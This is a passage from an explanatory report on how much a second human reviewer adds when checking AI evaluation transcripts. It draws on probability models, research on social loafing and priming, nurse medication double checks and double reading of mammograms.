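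A second reviewer adds most on defects of moderate difficulty. If each reviewer misses a defect with probability q, the probability that the first misses it and the second catches it is q × (1 − q). This is about 5% for the easy defects, 25% for the hard ones, and zero for a defect that no reviewer can see, such as a fault in the scoring code that leaves no trace in the transcripts.

### Combining the verdicts

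So far a defect has counted as caught if either reviewer flags it. Organisations can also require both reviewers to flag a transcript, take the majority verdict of three, or send disagreements to a third person for arbitration, as some breast screening programmes do. The table compares these rules for reviewers who each catch 75% of defects and wrongly flag 5% of sound transcripts. The arbitrator reads only the disputed transcripts and spends longer on each, so the table assumes they catch 95% of the defects they see and wrongly flag 1% of the sound transcripts.

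| Rule | Defects caught (of 20), equal difficulty | Defects caught (of 20), half easy and half hard | False alarms (of 980) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 15.0 | 15.0 | 49 |
| Either of two flags | 18.8 | 18.0 | 96 |
| Both must flag | 11.3 | 12.1 | 2 |
| Majority of three | 16.9 | 15.7 | 7 |
| Two reviewers, then arbitration | 18.4 | 17.7 | 3 |

A sign-off rule that "both reviewers must agree" is ambiguous. If both must agree that a result is sound before anyone may use it, either can stop it, so the pair catches more defects than one reviewer would. The pair catches fewer than one reviewer if both must flag a problem before anyone investigates, because each can in effect overrule the other.

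When some defects are hard to spot, a majority vote of three reviewers catches only slightly more defects than one reviewer does (15.7 compared with 15), although it removes most of the false alarms. Each reviewer has only a 55% chance of flagging a hard defect, and a majority vote raises that to only about 57%.

Arbitration gives much better results for less work. The two reviewers would disagree on about 100 transcripts if the defects were equally difficult, so the arbitrator reads a tenth of what a full third reviewer would. An arbitrator no better than the others would produce the same verdicts as a majority vote of three reviewers. But arbitration can't catch a defect that both reviewers passed, because the arbitrator never sees it.

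The false alarm figures assume that reviewers raise false alarms independently. In practice, some sound transcripts probably look odd to every reviewer. Requiring two flags would then remove fewer false alarms than the table suggests, and accepting a flag from either reviewer would add fewer.

Some of the gain from a second reviewer comes from flagging more items. When either reviewer can flag an item, the number of false alarms nearly doubles, from 49 to 96. By the signal detection arithmetic used earlier, a single reviewer who lowered their threshold enough to raise the same 96 false alarms would catch about 17 defects. So one reviewer could achieve roughly half of the second reviewer's apparent contribution by flagging more. The other half is harder to get from one person, and a second reviewer may also look at passages that the first one skipped.

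### Estimating what both reviewers missed

Two separate reviews can also help a team estimate how many defects remain. The technique, capture-recapture, comes from counting wild animals. Biologists catch and mark some fish, release them, and later catch a second batch. If half of the second batch are marked, the first catch was probably about half of the population.

Reviewers take the place of the two catches. Suppose Alice and Bob each find 15 real defects, and 11 are on both lists. Bob found 11 of Alice's 15, which suggests that he catches about 73% of defects. If his own 15 are 73% of the total, there are about 20:

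estimated total = (Alice's defects × Bob's defects) ÷ defects found by both = (15 × 15) ÷ 11 ≈ 20.5

Together the two reviewers found 19 different defects (15 + 15 − 11), so an estimated one or two remain. The team doesn't need to know the reviewers' miss rates in advance, but it has to confirm which flags are correct and decide when two flags describe the same defect.

The estimate is too low if the reviewers tend to miss the same defects. With the mixture of easy and hard defects, they would typically have 12 in common instead of 11, and the estimated total would be 18.75. They would have found 18 different defects, so the estimate would imply that less than one remained, when the true number is 2. A shared blind spot would cause a larger error. If the evaluation also had five defects in scoring code that neither reviewer opened, both lists and their overlap would stay the same, and so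 would the estimate.

A team can't easily detect this from the overlap alone. Even if the misses were independent, two reviewers who each found 15 of 20 defects would have 12 in common about 29% of the time by chance. Sharing information makes the estimate worse, because a reviewer who has seen a colleague's list will find more of the same defects, and the larger overlap makes it seem that fewer remain. It is safer to treat the estimate as a minimum. If it is five remaining defects, the team should keep looking, but an estimate of zero is only weak evidence that the work is finished.

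### When another reviewer is worth the cost

Another reviewer is worth paying for if:

extra defects caught × cost of missing one > cost of the review + extra false alarms × cost of resolving one

A second reading of the 1,000 transcripts takes another 167 hours at ten minutes each. If either reviewer can flag an item, the second reviewer also adds about 47 false alarms at an hour each, which brings the added time to roughly 213 hours. How much the second reviewer helps depends on how often both reviewers miss the same items.

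| Additional reviewer | Extra defects caught | Hours per extra defect |
|---|---|---|
| Second, independent misses | 3.75 | 57 |
| Second, half easy and half hard defects | 2.95 | 72 |
| Second, high dependence | 1.9 | 114 |
| Third, half easy and half hard defects | 1.1 | 185 |

These figures also assume that reviewers don't ease off because a colleague is checking too, though people in social loafing experiments often do. The prevalence of defects matters even more than dependence between reviewers. If only 2 of the 1,000 transcripts were defective instead of 20, a second reviewer would still need about as many hours but would catch a tenth as many defects, so each additional defect caught would take more than 700 hours.

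Catching a defect that could hide a dangerous capability is worth 72 hours of work, or even 700. But reviewers have limited time before a release, so a second review should be compared with other uses of that time. In this example, asking the existing reviewer to flag more readily takes under 30 hours per extra defect caught, as long as the reviewer is noticing the defects. Recomputing the scores from lower-level logs may take a few days and can expose faults that reading the transcripts cannot reveal. Adding a second reader of the same transcripts makes most sense after the team has taken these quicker steps.

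A second reviewer also adds little when one fault repeats many times, because a single reviewer who finds one instance can usually find the rest. The condition favours a second reviewer when the defects are separate, fairly hard to spot and serious if missed.

### Choosing reviewers who work differently

A pair can do better than independence if the defects that are hard for one reviewer are easy for the other. Littlewood and Miller extended Eckhardt and Lee's model in 1989 to cover this. Shryane gives a version for people looking for faults:

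chance that both miss = (A's average miss rate × B's average miss rate) + covariance of their miss rates across defects

The covariance is positive if both reviewers find the same defects hard to catch, and negative if they find different ones hard. Suppose Alice reads transcripts and Bob recomputes scores from the logs. Alice misses half of the defects 5% of the time and the rest 45% of the time, and Bob's rates are reversed. Each misses 25% on average, but the chance that both miss a given defect is 0.05 × 0.45, or 2.25%. On average, fewer than one of the 20 defects would get past them, compared with about two if both worked the way Alice does.

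Shryane tested the idea with 85 people, mostly students, who looked for 16 faults in a simplified railway signalling program. Some were checkers, who read the code, and others were testers, who tried out its behaviour in a simulation. Everybody worked alone, and Shryane calculated what each possible pair would have found between them.

| Pair | Faults found if misses were independent | Faults actually found |
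|---|---|---|
| Two checkers | 85% | 80% |
| Two testers | 76% | 71% |
| A checker and a tester | 81% | 82% |

Checkers found 61% of the faults on average and testers found 51%, so individual scores alone would favor pairing two checkers. Mixed pairs found 82%, compared with 80% for pairs of checkers, but the difference was not statistically significant, and Shryane cautions that this was a toy task with novices. It is more informative to compare each pair with the result expected if its two members missed faults independently. Pairs who used the same method fell about five percentage points short of that result, while mixed pairs did not.

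Differences in method mattered much more than differences between people. Shryane also measured personality, thinking style and ability, and differences in these had almost no relation to how many faults a pair found. If that holds for evaluation review, giving two reviewers different jobs is more useful than choosing reviewers who differ in these ways.

A mixed pair isn't always better, however. Testers missed only 29% of the faults that affected safety, while checkers missed 47%. If misses were independent, two testers would both miss about 8% of these faults, and a tester and a checker roughly 13%. Some dependence between the testers would narrow that gap, but an organisation that cares mainly about one kind of defect might still do best with two people who are good at finding it. A single reviewer who misses 5% of faults also does better than two independent reviewers who each miss 25%.

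Swain and Guttmann use the example of a person checking their own tax return to illustrate what working differently involves. If the person adds up a column of figures from top to bottom twice, they are likely to repeat any mistake. Adding from bottom to top the second time makes this less likely, although they may still read a badly written 3 as an 8. If they wait a day and redo the sums from scratch, the arithmetic is close to independent, but they will probably misread an ambiguous instruction the same way. A tax firm that receives a wrong but believable record of expenses can't detect the problem at all.

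Two people who review an AI evaluation from the same processed logs have the same problem as the tax firm, and any two readers of Liu's airline records would have had it too. The second reviewer needs to start from different evidence, such as the lower-level logs, the scoring code or a fresh run of the task.

A team can test whether its reviewers miss different things by planting defects and recording who misses which. If each reviewer misses 25 of 100 planted defects, and their misses are independent, both would be expected to miss about 6 of the same defects. If they both miss 10, the second reviewer is missing 40% of what the first missed, and the pair is weaker than it would be if their misses were independent. If they both miss only 2, they complement each other. The team should compare individual defects, because grouping them into types can mislead. When Shryane grouped the railway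 faults by the signalling rule they broke, the benefit of mixing methods almost disappeared, and when he grouped them by whether they affected safety, the benefit looked larger than it was.

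## Why do two reviewers sometimes catch no more than one?

The calculations so far assume that a reviewer works as hard, and judges as freely, with a colleague as alone. Shryane's study could not test this, because the volunteers all worked alone. Other psychologists have tested it, mostly with volunteers who monitored simulated factories or searched pictures. In some of these experiments, two people caught no more than one person working alone.

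### Sharing a task with a partner

Social loafing means putting less effort into a task because other people share it. In the classic example, Ringelmann found in 1913 that pairs pulling a rope pulled 7% less than their combined ability and groups of eight pulled 51% less, according to *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)* (Bertović, 2016). Poor coordination could explain some of that loss, but in 1974 Ingham and colleagues also found that people pulled less when they only believed that others were pulling with them.

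People monitoring a machine can also leave the work to somebody else. In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016) had 36 volunteers run a simulated chemical plant for 48 minutes. An automated system made 144 reports on reaction chambers, and the volunteers could verify each report by opening two readings. They had five seconds to start checking, and they also had to do mental arithmetic and exchange coolant. Some volunteers worked alone. Others learned that the person at the next workstation was checking the same reports and that the researchers would score them only as a pair.

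Volunteers working alone fully checked 112 of the 144 reports on average, while those with a partner each checked 85. Pairs averaged 125 reports, counting any that either partner had checked, which was not significantly better than one person working alone. The pairs' lead was largest at the start and had almost disappeared by the end, mainly because people working alone checked more as the session went on.

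That experiment measured only how much people checked, because the automated system never failed. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018), volunteers did a similar task in which the system sometimes failed. Those who shared the monitoring and expected only a team score found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and the two partners together found no more than one person did. Volunteers with partners who expected feedback on their own performance did about as well as people working alone, so their pairs did better than one person. *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* (Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel, 2013) had earlier found that expecting individual feedback reduced loafing.

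Whether a 25% drop cancels the benefit of a partner depends on how much one person would catch alone. The table assumes that the partners' misses are independent.

| One person alone | Pair, both at full effort | Pair, each catching 25% fewer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 61% |
| 75% | 94% | 81% |
| 90% | 99% | 89% |
| 95% | 99.8% | 92% |

The benefit disappears when one person would catch about 89% alone. Cymek's result could mean that people working alone were very good, or that partners tended to miss the same failures. If the two reviewers in the running example loafed this much, they would miss about 3.8 of the 20 defects, compared with 5 for one reviewer and 1.25 for a pair at full effort. The second reviewer would add nothing only if each reviewer's catch rate fell from 75% to 50%.

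Loafing may be a bigger problem in larger groups. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey cite a calculation by Sagan (2004) in which loafing makes people about 15% less reliable with each person added. Groups of two or three would still do better than one person, but larger groups would eventually do worse.

### Seeing the first verdict

Partners in the monitoring experiments worked at the same time, whereas a second reviewer usually starts after the first has finished. Cymek and Manzey studied sequential checking in 2022, in two experiments that Cymek (2024) summarises in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*. Volunteers again did three tasks at once. One was checking the quality of chemical products, which they did alone, as the first of two checkers, or as the second.

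In one experiment, the second checkers saw the verdicts of a highly reliable first checker and substantially reduced their own checking. They didn't put the effort they saved into the task that was theirs alone. *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) adds that they checked less often as time went on and missed more of the remaining defects than people working alone did. In the other experiment, the second checkers did not see the first verdicts, and neither checker loafed. Pairs found more defects than one person in both experiments, so loafing reduced the benefit of a second checker but did not remove it.

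Cymek then ran an experiment in which volunteers had only one task. They searched 320 blurred images, made to resemble mammograms, for the letter E. Only one image in ten contained an E, and some contained a misleading F. The volunteers could sharpen only a small square at a time, which let the software record how much of each image they inspected and for how long. After about nine seconds on an image, the frame changed colour, but they could keep searching.

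The first of these experiments was blinded and had 60 volunteers. In the second experiment, which had 57 volunteers, the software showed the second inspectors marks from a fictitious colleague. Those marks were correct for the first three quarters of the images, then stopped, as though the colleague had tired. The table shows the share of targets people found. For the second experiment, it covers only the last quarter of the images.

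| | Alone | First inspector | Second inspector | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinded | 40% | 50% | 46% | 71% |
| Second inspector saw marks | 36% | 44% | 34% | 67% |

Pairs did far better than one person both times. The differences between individuals were not statistically significant, although second inspectors who saw marks spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors and 7.6 for people working alone. Part of the gap between first and second inspectors may therefore come from first inspectors trying harder because they knew a colleague would see their marks.

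The advantage of the pairs is less impressive than it looks. Cymek afterwards combined the scores of volunteers who had not worked together, counting a target as found if either person had marked it. A pair scored this way can't do worse than its better member, so it will beat the average individual unless both put in much less effort. The finding that blinded inspectors showed no sign of loafing is more informative, but with only about 20 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only large differences.

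The second experiment also provides little evidence about what happens when a second inspector sees an ordinary colleague's work, because the fictitious colleague found every target for three quarters of the session, while the real first inspectors found fewer than half.

### Checking a weak colleague

People may work harder if they think a colleague is doing badly, which psychologists call social compensation. Bertović came across it when she set out to demonstrate loafing among inspectors. Her volunteers, mostly trainees in non-destructive testing, examined ultrasound images of a component of a copper canister for nuclear waste. The 20 images contained 37 indications, which are signals that may come from a defect, and the volunteers had to find and measure each one.

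In the first experiment, 29 people did the task twice, once alone and once believing that someone else would repeat it after them. They missed about one indication on average both times. That doesn't rule out loafing, since there were hardly any misses, and people who repeat a task within an hour or two may do it the same way.

In the second experiment, 55 people checked a report supposedly written by another inspector. It had 13 errors: three missing indications, eight wrong sizes and two false alarms. Bertović told some of the checkers that the inspector had many years of experience and expected this group to loaf more, but they didn't. Most checkers rated their own work above the inspector's, probably because they had seen the errors.

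After the checkers had reviewed the report, fewer missed indications and false alarms remained than it had originally contained. Cymek writes that the fictitious inspector found only 66% of the indications, but Bertović's own figure was about 92%. The inspector looked poor because of the number of errors of all kinds.

An experiment by Conte and Jacobs (1997), which both Cymek and Bertović describe, is closer to reviewing an AI evaluation because it involved reading. Participants looked for 12 errors in a document. When they thought a highly reliable person had already checked it, they spent less time and missed more errors than people working alone. This did not happen when the first checker seemed less reliable.

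A second reviewer may therefore be least careful when the first reviewer has the best record. This is a bad time to be less careful, because any defects the first reviewer missed are likely to be hard to find.

### Effort, priming and deference

Loafing is only one reason a second review may add little. A reviewer who works just as hard may still be primed by the first reviewer's findings. A reviewer may also notice a problem but say nothing, deferring to a respected colleague who has already approved the result.

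How long reviewers spend and how much they check can reveal a loss of effort. Cymek and Manzey's second checkers opened fewer readings, which is hard to explain except as reduced effort. But these measures can miss a loss of attention. In *Lean back or lean in?*, people with a robot partner inspected as much as people working alone but found fewer defects.

Priming may have affected the checkers in Bertović's second experiment. They corrected many of the missing indications, but on average they ended with as many wrong sizes as were in the report they were given. People who measured from scratch in her first experiment got only five or six sizes wrong. The printed sizes may have made wrong measurements look acceptable, although the two groups were not matched and the tasks differed.

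In Cymek's second experiment, inspectors who saw a colleague's marks raised 0.4 false alarms each, compared with 1.6 for people working alone. They may have taken an unmarked area as a sign that nothing was there. That would be reasonable if the colleague was reliable, but in a real review it would make the second reviewer less likely to question a result the first had passed. They also tended to agree less than first inspectors that they had worked as hard as they would have alone, so some may have consciously treated the second inspection as a quick check.

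Evidence for deference comes mostly from surveys and interviews. Bertović cites a 1986 survey in which 66% of inspectors thought they were unlikely to find indications that another inspector had missed. She also describes Clarke's (2005) explanation that a checker can overlook a plainly visible error because they trust a colleague's competence. Most of the experiments could not test whether people keep quiet about an error, because the volunteers never had to tell a colleague they disagreed.

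All three problems can arise when reviewers work together. In *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task*, McMullan, Aryal and colleagues (2025) had 198 participants work in pairs to look for misrouted trains in a 32-minute simulation. Those who checked independently were more accurate than those who collaborated. Participants were also more accurate when they only had to match information than when they had to analyse and combine it, which is closer to what a transcript reviewer does. Interruptions made no measurable difference.

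McMullan and colleagues compared two kinds of pair and report no group that checked alone, so their experiment can't show that an independent second check is worth having, or that a collaborating pair is worse than one person. It also doesn't show whether independent pairs did better because collaborators made less effort, steered each other's attention or avoided disagreement. Hospital research has a similar gap. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* reports that few studies specify whether the second nurse's check was independent.

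### Nine studies that found no advantage

The most discouraging evidence comes from a systematic review, *Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks* (McMullan, Urwin and colleagues, 2023). The review found only nine quantitative studies of two-person checking outside health care. Two concerned aviation, three chemical manufacturing, and four proofreading or visual search. Two people did not detect errors better than one in any of them. However, pairs did find more defects than one person in Cymek and Manzey's experiments, which were published only months before the review. The review probably doesn't include those experiments, since its result would otherwise have been less uniform.

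Part of the disagreement may come from what researchers counted. Cymek and colleagues point out that the two chemical plant monitoring studies before the 2016 experiment compared individuals in a team with individuals working alone. They did not compare the combined performance of two people with one person's. If the review counts such studies, "not superior" means that each member of a pair did no better than a person alone, though the pair could still have caught more between them.

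The tasks also left different amounts of room for improvement. In Cymek's search for letters, one person found only 40% of the targets, so a second could add a great deal. Monitoring an automated plant is easier, and so many people working alone scored almost perfectly in the earlier studies that those studies could hardly have shown a benefit from adding a second. In the aviation studies, two-person crews used the same automated aid, so a wrong instruction or a missing warning could mislead both people.

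Blinding alone does not explain whether a second reviewer helps. Cymek and Manzey's pairs did better than one person even when the second checker saw the first verdict. In the 2016 monitoring experiment, neither partner was alerted when the other found an error, yet the pairs showed no significant advantage. Hiding a verdict doesn't stop people from loafing if they know someone else is covering the same work and nobody will measure their own share.

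Time probably matters more. Monitoring partners faced the same short deadlines while doing other tasks, so both could be busy when a report appeared. Cymek's inspectors each had their own time with an image, and together they spent 15 seconds on it, compared with 8 for one person. She did not test one inspector with twice the time, so her results don't show how much of the benefit came from the extra time rather than the second person. This matters to an organisation deciding whether to pay for another reviewer, because a second reading by the same person may be easier to arrange.

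Finally, some of the studies may have been too small to detect a benefit. In the 2016 experiment, pairs left 19 reports unchecked and people alone left 32, a 40% reduction that was not statistically significant. If the true difference were that large, an experiment with about 18 scores on each side, as this one had, would detect it only about one time in four. Detecting it four times in five would take about 75 scores on each side. But small samples are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because if nine studies each had a one-in-four chance of detecting a real benefit, all nine would miss it only about 8% of the time.

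These differences resolve most of the apparent conflict. When one person would miss a lot, two people searching separately will probably catch more than one would alone. The gain can disappear when they share a monitoring task, have little time and expect to be scored only as a pair. The review therefore gives good reason to doubt that adding a person always helps, but little reason to think that a second reading of a difficult transcript would find nothing.

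### How far laboratory results carry over

Most volunteers in the Berlin experiments were students or young adults, paid about €15 or €20 for a session of about an hour. They had no professional reputation to protect, and missing a letter E would harm nobody. A person signing off a test for dangerous capabilities has stronger reasons to be careful. But reviewers who have worked together for years may trust each other more than strangers do. Reviewers under pressure before a release also have other tasks competing for their attention, as did the volunteers who loafed most.

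Being watched can also change how people work. Bertović describes a 2009 study by Gaal and colleagues in which experienced inspectors took hours over an area they would normally have inspected far more quickly. They feared that their superiors would judge their performance. Once the researchers promised them anonymity, they worked as usual. Cymek suspects that people may loaf more in the field because they may feel less observed there than in a laboratory.

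The evidence also comes from a small group of researchers. Manzey took part in several of the monitoring experiments and in the 2022 study, and he examined Bertović's thesis at the same Berlin university. The similar tasks make the results easier to compare, but other groups would need to repeat the studies with professional reviewers before anyone could estimate how much loafing occurs in evaluation work.

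### Blinding and individual feedback

Even so, the remedies that worked in these experiments are easy enough to use before that evidence exists. The second reviewer of an AI evaluation can write down their findings before seeing the first reviewer's. The two can then compare lists, so the first reviewer knows a colleague will see their work.

Bertović explains that German nuclear safety rules require something similar for manual ultrasonic tests of the most critical components. An inspector for the plant owner and one for the authorities each run the test without seeing the other's results, then discuss their findings until they largely agree. The arrangement isn't perfect, because the two often know each other and may know what earlier inspections found. Experts told her that in other industries the second check is often just a supervisor reading the report sheet.

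Blinding keeps the first reviewer from influencing what the second looks for, but it doesn't guarantee that either will put in the effort. The team also needs to measure each reviewer separately and tell them beforehand that it will. Planted defects make this possible, since a joint list of findings doesn't show what each person would have missed. In the monitoring experiments, expecting individual feedback was enough to make people with a partner check more.

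Giving reviewers different jobs may also help. People tend to loaf less when they think their contribution is unique, so the only reviewer recomputing the scores has less reason to assume that a colleague has already done it. This prediction comes from research on other kinds of teamwork, and none of these experiments compared reviewers with different jobs to reviewers with the same job.

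## Do compulsory double checks reduce errors at work?

Two medical practices show what double checks do outside the laboratory. Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain medicines before a patient receives them, and in many European countries two radiologists read every mammogram taken for breast cancer screening. Double reading of mammograms has had much better results than double-checking of medicines.

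### 298 nurses in Sydney

Between April and September 2016, observers followed 298 nurses at a children's hospital in Sydney as they gave 5,140 doses of medicine. The observers recorded each dose and how the nurses checked it. A reviewer who did not know which doses the nurses had double-checked then compared these notes with the patients' records to find errors, such as a wrong drug, dose or infusion rate.

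Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of the doses. The policy had long instructions, with a flow chart, that the first nurse must not tell the second what to expect. Nurses nearly always called a colleague over, but only 1.0% of these doses received an independent check. Another 92.5% received a primed check, in which the first nurse gave away a detail in at least one step. Some of these checks may therefore have been mostly independent. The remaining 6.5% of doses received an incomplete check or none.

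Double-checking made no clear difference to errors in these doses. Nurses made 72 errors per 100 doses with a double check and 71 without one. After the researchers adjusted for 13 characteristics of the patients, nurses and circumstances, the odds of an error were 11% lower with a double check (odds ratio 0.89, 95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21). The true effect could be a reduction of about a third in the odds or an increase of about a fifth. The range is wide partly because nurses complied so often that only 231 doses were left for comparison. The result makes a large benefit from primed checks unlikely, but it can't rule out a modest one. There were only 36 independent checks, too few to test whether those work.

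A double check was optional for the other 1,577 doses, which included vitamins and skin creams. Nurses double-checked 416 of them and made 29 errors per 100 doses, compared with 37 per 100 when they worked alone (odds ratio 0.71, 0.54 to 0.95). Independence can't explain this better result, because only seven of the voluntary checks were independent.

The voluntary result may have more to do with who chose to check, and when, than with the check itself. Nurses were more likely to ask for a check if they had less than two years' experience, were not doing something else at the same time, or were working after six in the evening. The researchers could adjust for circumstances they had recorded, but not for whether a nurse felt unsure or was especially careful. If nurses asked for checks on the doses that worried them, the checked doses were riskier, and the real benefit is larger than the result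 suggests. But if careful nurses asked more often, some of the apparent benefit came from their care rather than from the check.

Nurses made 17 dose errors per 100 doses with a voluntary check and 29 without. Subtracting these from the totals leaves about 12 other errors per 100 doses with a check and 8 without, so the whole advantage came from dose errors. A plausible explanation is that a nurse who doubts a calculation asks a colleague about it, and the colleague actually works it out. A rule requiring a second nurse for every dose would not reproduce this, because the first nurse usually has no particular question to ask.

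Each double check took 6.4 minutes of the second nurse's time, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses, not counting the time spent looking for a colleague. The researchers estimated that compulsory checks used 133 nursing hours a day across the hospital and cost about 2.7 million Australian dollars a year.

### A trial of independent checks

A randomised trial published in March 2026 compared having one nurse check medicines with having two nurses check them independently, which the Sydney observers could not do. In a simulated ward, 41 pairs of nurses from two children's hospitals prepared and gave medicines, some of which contained planted errors. Each pair worked under both rules.

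Nurses checking alone caught 66.3% of the errors, and independent double checks caught 77.7%. After adjustment, double checks caught 11% more errors than single checks (confidence interval 1% to 21%). They also took about five minutes longer for each set of medicines.

This is a real gain, but only about half of what would be expected if the two nurses' misses were statistically independent. In that case, two nurses who each catch 66.3% of errors would catch 88.6% between them. The actual pairs did about as well as the nuclear engineers' formula predicts for high dependence, even though the nurses were not supposed to share their findings. Loafing may explain part of the shortfall, since nurses with less than five years' experience caught 26% more errors when checking alone than when they were the first of two checkers.

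The benefit also appeared only among experienced nurses, whose detection rate rose from 63.2% alone to 82.5% with an independent double check. The rate for less experienced nurses went from 73.0% to 67.0%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Oddly, the less experienced nurses did better alone than the experienced ones, so the difference between the groups needs confirmation before a hospital bases a policy on it.

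### A dispute over thirteen studies

Before that trial, the evidence on double checks was so limited that experts interpreted it in opposite ways. In their systematic review, *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019), Koyama and colleagues found only 13 hospital studies and rated three of them as good. They concluded that there was not enough evidence that double checks lead to fewer errors than single checks. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American patient-safety organisation, replied a few weeks later in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them*.

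They disagreed partly about one experiment, in which 43 pairs of emergency and intensive care nurses treated a simulated patient with sepsis. The researchers planted two errors, a wrong vial and a wrong dose. ISMP's earlier article, *Independent Double Checks*, gives the share of pairs who detected each error.

| Planted error | Single check | Double check |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong vial | 54% | 100% |
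| Wrong dose | 9% | 33% |

ISMP counts the experiment as evidence for double checks. Koyama and colleagues summarise it as showing no significant association, which is true of the dosing error but a harsh reading of the vial result. They also point out a more basic problem with the design. The double-check group gave insulin and the single-check group gave midazolam, a sedative. Nurses may be warier of insulin whatever the rule. On the other hand, four of the 22 single-check pairs double-checked anyway, which would shrink the difference between the groups.

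Even if the experiment's results are taken at face value, pairs of nurses missed a wrong dose two times out of three. To catch it, they had to calculate the right dose from the patient's weight, whereas they could spot a wrong vial by reading the label. In some pairs, the first nurse voiced a concern and the second wrongly reassured them. Researchers could rarely observe this kind of deference in laboratory studies of checking.

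ISMP's strongest argument is that all seven studies that tested double checks found fewer errors with them. If double checks made no difference and the studies were sound, all seven would favour them by chance only one time in 128. But several were unsound. One compared four reported errors in seven months with double checks to five in seven months with single checks. Another relied on nurses to report their own errors in the double-check group, while researchers searched the medical records of the single-check group. That difference would make double checks look better even if they did nothing. In a third, nine of ten errors reached the patient despite a double check, compared with 16 of 23 after a single check.

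The largest of the seven studies is more persuasive. Three wards for elderly patients took turns using single and double checks over 46 weeks and 129,234 doses, and recorded 2.1 errors per 1,000 doses with double checks and 3.0 with single checks. But the study relied partly on staff filing incident reports. Among medicines that required a double check, the Sydney observers counted more than 200 times as many errors per dose as the wards recorded. Different patients and definitions explain some of that gap, but incident reports clearly miss most errors, and a study that counts only reported errors reveals little about the rest.

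The two sides are closer on policy than the dispute suggests. ISMP recommends independent double checks only for a few high-risk medicines and tasks, and wants hospitals to consider stronger measures first, such as barcode scanning. Its earlier article claims that independent double checks can detect up to 95% of errors and so cut an error rate from 10% to 0.5%. Readers should treat that claim with caution, because the 95% comes from studies of pharmacy work and the same table includes the sepsis experiment's 33% for a wrong dose.

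### A hospital that went back to single checks

*Leveraging Single-Checks to Improve Medication Safety* (Konwinski, Miller and Steenland, 2021) describes at least four projects in five years at Helen DeVos Children's Hospital in Michigan to make nurses follow the double-check procedure better. None appreciably changed the error rate. After another error in 2019, a team at the hospital studied how the procedure worked in its paediatric intensive care unit. Nurses spent an average of 7.5 minutes, and sometimes more than half an hour, finding a colleague while the computer stayed locked and the patient waited for the medicine.

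The unit then let one nurse check most of the medicines that had required two. It kept the old rule for chemotherapy and intravenous nutrition, and left out its cardiac patients. The rate of errors involving the listed medicines fell from 1.21% to 0.78% in the following year. Nurses now looked for a colleague only when they had a question. They spent 95% less time looking, which saved roughly five hours of nursing time a day.

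Dropping a useless check should leave the error rate unchanged, so a fall of about a third needs another explanation. Nurses may have taken more care once they knew that nobody would check after them, and they had fewer interruptions. But the unit had no comparison group. The hospital's later analysis also used reported errors, and if the first figures did too, some of the fall could reflect fewer reports rather than fewer errors, because a nurse working alone has no colleague to notice a mistake and report it.

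That later analysis, by Konwinski in 2024, covered 37,968 doses over 40 months. According to Patient Safety Solutions, double checks did not lower the rate of medication errors, the length of hospital stays or the number of deaths. A double check took 9.7 minutes on average and a single check took 1.94. Counting deaths and measuring hospital stays doesn't depend on anybody filing a report. But few medication errors are serious enough to affect either, so these measures could easily miss a modest benefit from double checks. The hospital's evidence that single checks were safer is fairly weak, though it has good evidence that they saved time.

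### What a second radiologist finds

In English breast screening, two readers examine each woman's mammograms and decide whether to recall her for more tests. If they disagree, a third reader or a small group decides. Each reader records a verdict, so researchers can count the cancers that only the second reader found.

Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2018), in *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening*, analysed a year of records for 805,206 women at 33 centres. Radiology Monthly (2019) reports that screening detected 7,055 cancers, including 627 that only the second reader had spotted. These increased the number found by about 10%, or one extra cancer for every 1,284 women. The first readers alone would have recalled 4.76% of the women. Recalling everyone either reader flagged would have raised this to 6.19%, but arbitration brought it down to 4.08%. Double reading with arbitration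 therefore found more cancers than the first readers would have alone and recalled about 5,400 fewer women.

In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018) studied 99,013 mammograms from a Dutch screening region that recalls a woman without arbitration if either reader flags her. *Cost-Effectiveness of Double Reading versus Single Reading of Mammograms* covers a smaller Spanish programme that settles disagreements by consensus or arbitration.

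| Programme | Cancers added by second reader | Increase in cancers found | Women recalled, one reader | Women recalled, two readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England, with arbitration | 627 | 10% | 4.8% | 4.1% |
| Netherlands, without arbitration | 82 | 13% | 3.0% | 3.6% |
| Spain, with consensus or arbitration | 11 | 8% | 4.6% | 4.8% |

The Spanish increase in cancers found was not statistically significant, which is unsurprising with only 11 extra cancers, but it is close to the English figure. In the Netherlands, the second reader added 530 false alarms along with the 82 extra cancers. That is about six false alarms per cancer, compared with fewer than four for the first reader.

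The extra cancers were less dangerous on average. In England, 30.5% of them were ductal carcinoma in situ, in which abnormal cells have not spread beyond the milk ducts, compared with 22.0% of the other cancers. Some cancers of this kind would never have harmed the patient. A second reader therefore probably improves health less than the count suggests.

Arbitration can also discard correct findings. When Dutch researchers asked a third reader to settle old disagreements, the estimated share of cancers detected fell from 83.1% to 76% for blinded readings. The third reader was not deciding about real patients, so the loss in practice may be smaller. AuntMinnieEurope's *Does double reading mammography make sense?* describes a Cambridge study in which consensus review reduced recalls without affecting cancer detection.

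### Hiding the first radiologist's verdict

English breast screening centres differ in whether the second reader can see the first reader's verdict. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) compared the two practices using data on 1,119,191 women from the CO-OPS trial, an English study of whether reading mammograms in a different order helps. In about a third of the second readings, the reader could not see the first verdict.

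Second readers who could see the first reader's decision copied some recalls, but there was no sign that they copied passes. When the first reader wanted to recall a woman, the second disagreed 38.6% of the time if blinded to that decision and 33.0% if not. Each copied recall skips arbitration because there is no disagreement to settle. When the first reader passed a mammogram, blinded and unblinded second readers were equally likely to recall the woman. This may be because first readers pass about 95% of mammograms, so seeing a pass gives the second reader little new information.

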